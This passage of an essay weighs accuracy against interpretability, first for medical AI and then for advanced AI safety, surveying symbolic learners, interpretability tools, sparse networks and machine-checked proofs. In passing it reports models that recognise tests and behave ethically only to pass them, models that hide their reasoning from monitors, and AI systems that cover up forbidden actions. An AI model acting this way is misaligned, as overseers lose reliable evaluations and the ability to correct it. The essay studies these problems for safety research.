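*"Just" accuracy?* (2022) summarises the philosopher Alex John London's influential 2019 argument that, where causal knowledge is incomplete, proof that something works matters more than an explanation of why. Doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, but this doesn't make it wrong to use. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure of its mechanism. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal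 of the breast and much surrounding tissue, because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed that this theory was false. On this view, choosing a less accurate system for its simplicity can harm patients whose illness it misses.

Rudin's side can make a strong reply that a validated accuracy holds only for conditions like those of the test. Rudin describes an x-ray classifier that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment rather than the patient. Such a model could become much less accurate when a hospital buys new machines. Complicated inputs also leave more room for data-entry errors. The COMPAS court score needs more than 130 facts about a person, so if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain at least one error. The score's accuracy on clean data would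 then be higher than its accuracy in court.

London's best answer is to demand better validation, in which developers test a system for one specific use, on varied data and in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards. On this view, the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk was not faulty, but using it for a question it was never validated to answer would be a mistake. Doctors could make the same mistake with a readable model if they took its associations for causes.

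The x-ray example also supports Rudin less clearly than it seems to. Researchers found the problem in a neural network despite its opacity. Rudin says that even an explanation of the black box would have exposed the problem, which implies that a fully interpretable model wasn't necessary in this case.

But the comparison with lithium is limited, because drug trials measure effects on patients, whereas an accuracy score only counts correct labels. A classifier can score well without improving anyone's health, for instance because doctors ignore its advice or follow it when it is wrong. London's standard is therefore much stricter than a high score on a test set, and results on MNIST or CIFAR-10 fall far short of it, whether the model is a neural network or a list of rules.

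Other philosophers argue that patients are owed more than accuracy. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain a decision provide less respectful and less effective care, even if the system behind it is reliable. Chan would allow black boxes only for patients in desperate situations, or as a spellchecker whose suggestions the doctor can confirm independently. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when an AI system helps decide who receives scarce medical resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) points out that families often dispute a decision to stop treatment because they don't know whether the doctors consider treatment hopeless or are saving resources. An unexplained prediction could make this worse, though greater accuracy might compensate.

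These objections don't automatically favour a symbolic learner. A doctor can't give a family a million clauses as a reason, and may be able to justify a decision from the patient's symptoms and test results without knowing how the model works. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations of a black box can help doctors justify decisions and make doctors and AI more accurate together. Such explanations are an alternative to giving up accuracy, but the HIVE experiments are a reason to test whether a particular explanation helps.

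Rudin and London disagree less about policy than their general positions suggest. Rudin, who denies that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict, proposes banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions, but only where an interpretable model performs equally well. London's concern is about less accurate models, so it doesn't apply there. Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. That would give buyers the value of e for their own decision, though they would still have to estimate p and d.

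## From image classifiers to the safety of advanced AI

London wants developers to validate a medical system for one specific use, but a single advanced AI model may draft a contract, repair a company's software and plan an experiment. Premise 4 of the substitution argument, which extends results on three small image datasets to such models, mostly fails. A large accuracy gap on photographs is some evidence that a symbolic learner can't compete with the best neural networks, but a small gap is hardly any evidence that it can. But people have more reason to look inside an advanced model than inside an image classifier, because tests may miss the advanced model's most serious faults.

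### How a general-purpose model differs from a classifier

Current AI systems can browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other AI agents, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains. They differ from the classifiers in the earlier comparisons in four ways:

| | Image classifier | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | one of ten classes | text, code or actions of any length |
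| Task | one decision | often many steps, each depending on earlier ones |
| Right answer | one label per image | often several good answers, or none that people agree on |
| Faults | wrong class | errors, but also unauthorised actions and unwanted aims |

A language model's output differs from an image classifier's partly in degree. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from many thousands, so it is a classifier with a huge number of classes. A symbolic learner could in principle do the same job, but success with ten classes is a poor guide to success with thousands. In Brändle and colleagues' tests on photographs, logic gate networks nearly matched a small MLP on up to 100 classes but fell behind with more. A Tsetlin machine with 8,000 clauses for each of 50,000 tokens would need 400 million clauses, unless the tokens shared them.

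Tasks with many steps can magnify a small gap. If every step has to be right and the error rate per step is e, then

P(completing n steps) = (1 − e)ⁿ

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 98%, the chance is 13.3%, so a gap of one percentage point per step becomes 23 points for the whole task. These figures hold only if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Real agents often notice a mistake and try again, an ability that accuracy on single images doesn't measure.

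The accuracy gap is undefined when a task has no fixed right answer. Someone has to judge each answer, and judges can disagree or be misled by an answer that only looks good.

Problems with a model's goals are the hardest to compare with anything in an image benchmark, where a fault is an error such as labelling a frog "ship". AISI wants overseers to detect mistakes, but also attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unapproved strategies. A model can do the last two competently, so higher accuracy may make them more dangerous.

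Tests can miss such faults if the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend. It had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then identified a pattern in the network's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction removed only part of the awareness, so the real rate could be higher.

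This is better support for premise 1 than anything in the image comparisons, because looking inside the model revealed a fault that its test score did not show. But the model was an ordinary neural network. A CIFAR-10 classifier treats test images like any others, so no result on CIFAR-10 can show whether people would find this kind of fault in a symbolic model.

### Symbolic learners beyond small images

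Symbolic learners can handle some language tasks. Hnilov's fuzzy Tsetlin machine, for instance, classified up to 91.8% of film reviews correctly, but the task only required labelling each review as positive or negative, not generating text.

Logic gate networks have come a little closer to open-ended output. Park and colleagues list extensions that compress images or restore damaged ones by removing noise, rain and the blocky patterns left by compression. These extensions output a whole picture instead of a class. But each damaged picture in a restoration test normally has a clean original, so the output can still be compared with a right answer.

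Of the earlier results, the algebraic method's search for Hamiltonian cycles is the closest to planning. These cycles are closed routes that visit every vertex of a graph exactly once. Each route has many steps, and a wrong early step can make the rest impossible. But the program received an exact description of the graph and the goal, while an agent handling a customer's complaint has no exact description of its situation or its goal.

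The developers of these methods claim little about larger scales. Neural networks usually improve as they grow, but Park and colleagues write that this is "not yet established in logic gate networks". Méndez and colleagues write that symbolic methods in general are common mainly in niche tasks that involve explicit reasoning or stored knowledge. Their claim for algebraic machine learning covers classification with up to 2,000 training examples.

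They also excluded networks already trained on other data, because they wanted to compare methods that start from scratch. That was reasonable for their question, but general-purpose models get most of their ability from training on enormous collections of text before anyone gives them a particular task. A tie with a network trained on 1,000 images is therefore very weak evidence of how the algebraic method would compare with these models.

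### Whether a large symbolic model would be readable

Many people who want symbolic AI for safety imagine a system assembled from parts with known jobs, such as a chess engine, an algebra program and a long list of facts, rather than a giant list of pixel rules. If someone changed the list of facts to say that penguins live in Canada instead of Antarctica, penguins would start to appear in the system's poems about Canada. In a neural network, the same fact may be spread over many weights, and changing them could affect unrelated answers.

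A second design separates the system's goals from its knowledge. The knowledge might be far too large to read, but people could still inspect the goals, where some of the worst faults would be.

Neuro-symbolic systems are a compromise that combines neural networks with symbolic parts. In one version, a search procedure looks for a short program whose steps are small neural networks. To add up a list of handwritten numbers, such a program might apply a digit recogniser to each image and sum the results. A person can read the program but not the recogniser. The hybrids that put a decision tree on top of a CNN's features have the same limitation, since a person can read the tree but not the features.

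The safety argument for all these designs is that structure limits what a system can do internally, so a fault is less likely to go unnoticed. A neural network that sorts a million test lists correctly could still fail on another list. But a programmer can read a ten-line sorting program and prove that it sorts every list.

Some safety researchers reply that symbolic models are readable mostly because of their labels. Probability textbooks often show a small diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram clear to a reader but play no part in the calculation. If random strings replaced "rain" and "sprinkler", every answer would stay the same, but the reader would lose the meaning. A diagram with a billion parts, learned by a program, would come without labels. Anyone who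 labelled one of these parts "tree" would still have to check whether it really responded to trees, and researchers face the same problem with a neuron.

The image results fit this criticism well. Tsetlin clauses are readable because their inputs are named pixels, whereas most gates in a large logic gate network have unnamed inputs. Information leakage in concept bottleneck models shows that the name given to a concept can also be wrong.

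The same researchers argue that much of the difficulty comes from the subject matter. A model that predicts human writing well has to contain, in some form, a great deal of what people write about, such as chemistry, gossip, law and the rules of cricket. Any model with that content would be hard to understand, whether it was made of weights or rules.

Size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. Game engines simulate physical objects, film studios use programs that model how light forms an image, and epidemiologists simulate the spread of disease across the world. These are large, useful symbolic models, and engineers can find and repair faults in them even though no single person understands the whole.

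But people wrote those programs, choosing and naming the parts as they went. We don't yet know whether a learning algorithm could produce something similarly well organised. Researchers have had some success in narrow domains, such as learned programs that draw handwritten characters stroke by stroke. Sceptics accept this but doubt that the approach would still work if the model had to know a billion times as much.

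A more modest defence is that a symbolic model may need fewer parts than a neural network of the same ability, and that its structure is known from the start. If researchers discovered that a neural network worked by applying a known inference procedure to a huge table of probabilities, they would celebrate, even if they still couldn't interpret the table. Someone who builds a symbolic model that way already knows this about it. This defence seems right, but it makes the advantage a matter of degree. A model with five parts is much easier to understand than one with 5,000, but models with a trillion or a quadrillion parts are both hopeless to understand without new tools.

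The image comparisons show that accurate symbolic models learned from raw pixels tend to be unreadable. They can't settle the dispute, because they don't include systems that engineers divide into named parts in advance.

### Whether developers would adopt it

Even a readable system would do little for safety if developers preferred a more capable one. AI researchers call the performance lost or extra money spent on a safer design its alignment tax. Critics of symbolic AI expect this tax to be prohibitive. They point out that specialists spent decades building separate systems for translation, speech and vision, and neural networks overtook them within a few years. They also note that evolution seems to have made animals more intelligent mainly by adding large numbers of similar, connected cells. But evolution works through small changes, so it might never have come across a different solution.

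Advocates draw a different lesson from chess. Programmers used to write rules by hand to judge positions, and these worked well until neural networks replaced them. The rules would presumably have kept improving with more effort. But people who want the strongest chess program now use a neural network, and a company choosing an AI model will probably decide the same way.

Many neural networks can be converted exactly into decision trees, usually enormous ones. The existence of these symbolic equivalents doesn't help much, because an algorithm that grows trees from data might still need an impossibly long time to find the same tree. Gradient descent is valuable because it finds good models with a reasonable amount of computation.

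Someone with a promising alternative could probably raise money for a company, but overtaking the leading developers with a new method would be far harder. A more plausible plan is to develop the method far enough to show that it works, is safer and would cause only a modest delay, and then persuade a leading developer to adopt it. Regulation or a halt in the progress of neural networks could make this easier.

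The accuracy gap on images is most informative here, though mainly as a warning. CIFAR-10 is an easy task by today's standards. If the best logic gate network is more than 12 percentage points behind the strongest neural networks on it, and each doubling in size improves accuracy by less, then its developers need strong reasons to expect it to compete on harder tasks. Matching an MLP is much weaker evidence that it could compete, since no developer of advanced AI would use a plain MLP on photographs.

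Images may be close to the worst case for symbolic methods. Recognising fur or a wheel depends on many small visual cues that nobody can put into words, whereas furniture and proofs have parts that people can name. The gap on CIFAR-10 could therefore exaggerate the alignment tax in more structured domains. It is also nearly irrelevant to a neuro-symbolic system that uses a neural network to process the pixels.

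### Interpreting trained networks

The most direct alternative is to keep the neural network and develop tools for interpreting it. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks completely by breaking them into components and working out how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where they can measure success.

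One reason for the change is that models reveal less of their reasoning in writing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led the model to act as it did, and they may not be able to learn this from its output.

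A tool from May 2026 translates a network's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model that they want to study. The first copy receives a list of numbers h, taken from inside the original model, and writes a description of it. The second copy sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers:

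h → written description → h′

Training rewards both copies for making h′ as close to h as possible. If the description left out something important, the second copy could not reconstruct the numbers well.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents assigned to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned.

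Rudin's objection to explanations made afterwards applies here. The training rewards a description only for helping the second copy, not for being true or even readable, so a description could sound plausible and be partly wrong. This is less serious for an investigator than for a judge or a patient, because a misleading clue wastes time, while a good one leads to evidence that others can confirm. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

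This approach leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged, so an accuracy gap on an image benchmark has no bearing on it. The figures that matter are how many real faults the tool finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Advocates of symbolic learners would need the same figures for their own models, but so far they have mostly published accuracies.

### Training networks to be sparse

Developers can also design a network to be easier to interpret from the start. In a sparse network, most weights are zero. If 990 of a unit's 1,000 incoming weights are zero, a researcher studying what the unit does has only ten incoming connections to follow. OpenAI trained language models of this kind in 2025.

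Slight pressure towards sparsity leaves the network almost as tangled as before, but strong pressure makes it much less capable for the same amount of computation. By one estimate, a useful level of sparsity makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. A researcher who worked on the method considers this pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on getting it to work at all. Even so, the researcher doesn't expect the method ever to match those behind the most advanced models.

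How much such a handicap matters depends on how fast computing budgets grow. If they grew fivefold every year and nothing else changed, a factor of 100 would mean a delay of 2.9 years, and a factor of 1,000 a delay of 4.3 years. A company racing its competitors would be unlikely to accept either. But researchers could still learn how language models work in general from a readable model that is a few years out of date, as biologists learn about human genes from flies.

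Sparsity need not make a network perform worse, since a restriction that suits the data can improve it, as convolution did for images. If researchers discovered the natural parts of language or planning, building them into a network could make it both more readable and more capable. This would remove the alignment tax, but it would also speed up AI progress, perhaps before people understood the models well enough to control them.

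The image comparisons are more relevant here than to interpretation, since truth-table networks have a similar adjustable trade-off, in which shorter tables are easier to read but lower the accuracy on CIFAR-10. The size of that loss doesn't predict the loss in language models. The useful measure for language models is the extra computation needed to reach the same ability, which test accuracies don't show.

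### Programs and proofs that a machine checks

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed having a neural network produce a program together with a mathematical proof that the program has some desired property. A separate, much simpler program then checks every step of the proof, so nobody needs to understand the network. The checker rejects a faulty proof whether the fault is a mistake or an attempt to deceive users.

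This recently became practical for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in work with the company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the method. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Their software turned each test into a formal statement, and Claude then proved that the program handles every input of up to 64 megabytes without a memory error.

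Fuzzing, like a test set, can find faults but can't show that there are none. While working on the proofs, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, where certain inputs could make the library write data beyond the space reserved for it.

The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions took some 600,000 lines, about 33 per instruction. Nobody will read all of that, or the 61 million gates of the largest logic gate network. But to rely on a proof, people need to understand only the statement at the top and trust the checker. The substitution argument does not account for the possibility that something can be checkable without being interpretable.

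The statement being proved is also the weak point, because it can omit a necessary requirement. If someone specifies only that the numbers in a sorting program's output must never decrease, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Similarly, a library without memory errors can still calculate wrong results. Claude's proofs also concern the instructions of one processor family, RISC-V, so they don't automatically cover the same library on a phone with a different chip.

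Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, had Claude translate some of the company's code into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news but note that it doesn't prove the code correct, because a proof covers only the model and the specification that someone wrote down. They argue that as proofs become easy to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and what to assume. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the sorting example shows that it is sound.

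An accuracy gap on an image benchmark doesn't matter for this route either, because only the network's output has to be symbolic. The network that writes the proof can be as opaque as any other. If anything, this route gives people less reason to replace neural networks, since they can use the most capable network available and reject whatever fails the check.

It doesn't prove anything about the network itself. An AI agent takes many actions that aren't programs, such as sending an email or advising a minister, and people can't state formally what would make these acceptable. Even a requirement that seems precise can be hard to prove. One example is that no action by an AI system may push the Earth's temperature outside the range in which people can survive. Proving this for a given action would require a formal model of its consequences for industry, politics and the climate. Some researchers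 would therefore try to prove something about how the system chooses its actions, but so far solvers handle only networks that are tiny compared with those in such systems.

Researchers also disagree about whether advanced AI needs absolute guarantees. People run nuclear reactors without proof that the operators will never make a mistake, relying instead on designs in which a single mistake isn't a disaster. The same approach could work for AI. A system is also unlikely to change the climate drastically by accident, so its aims may matter more than the correctness of every output. Others reply that people are handing more and more decisions to AI, which leaves fewer independent safeguards if a widely used model turns out to have the wrong aims.
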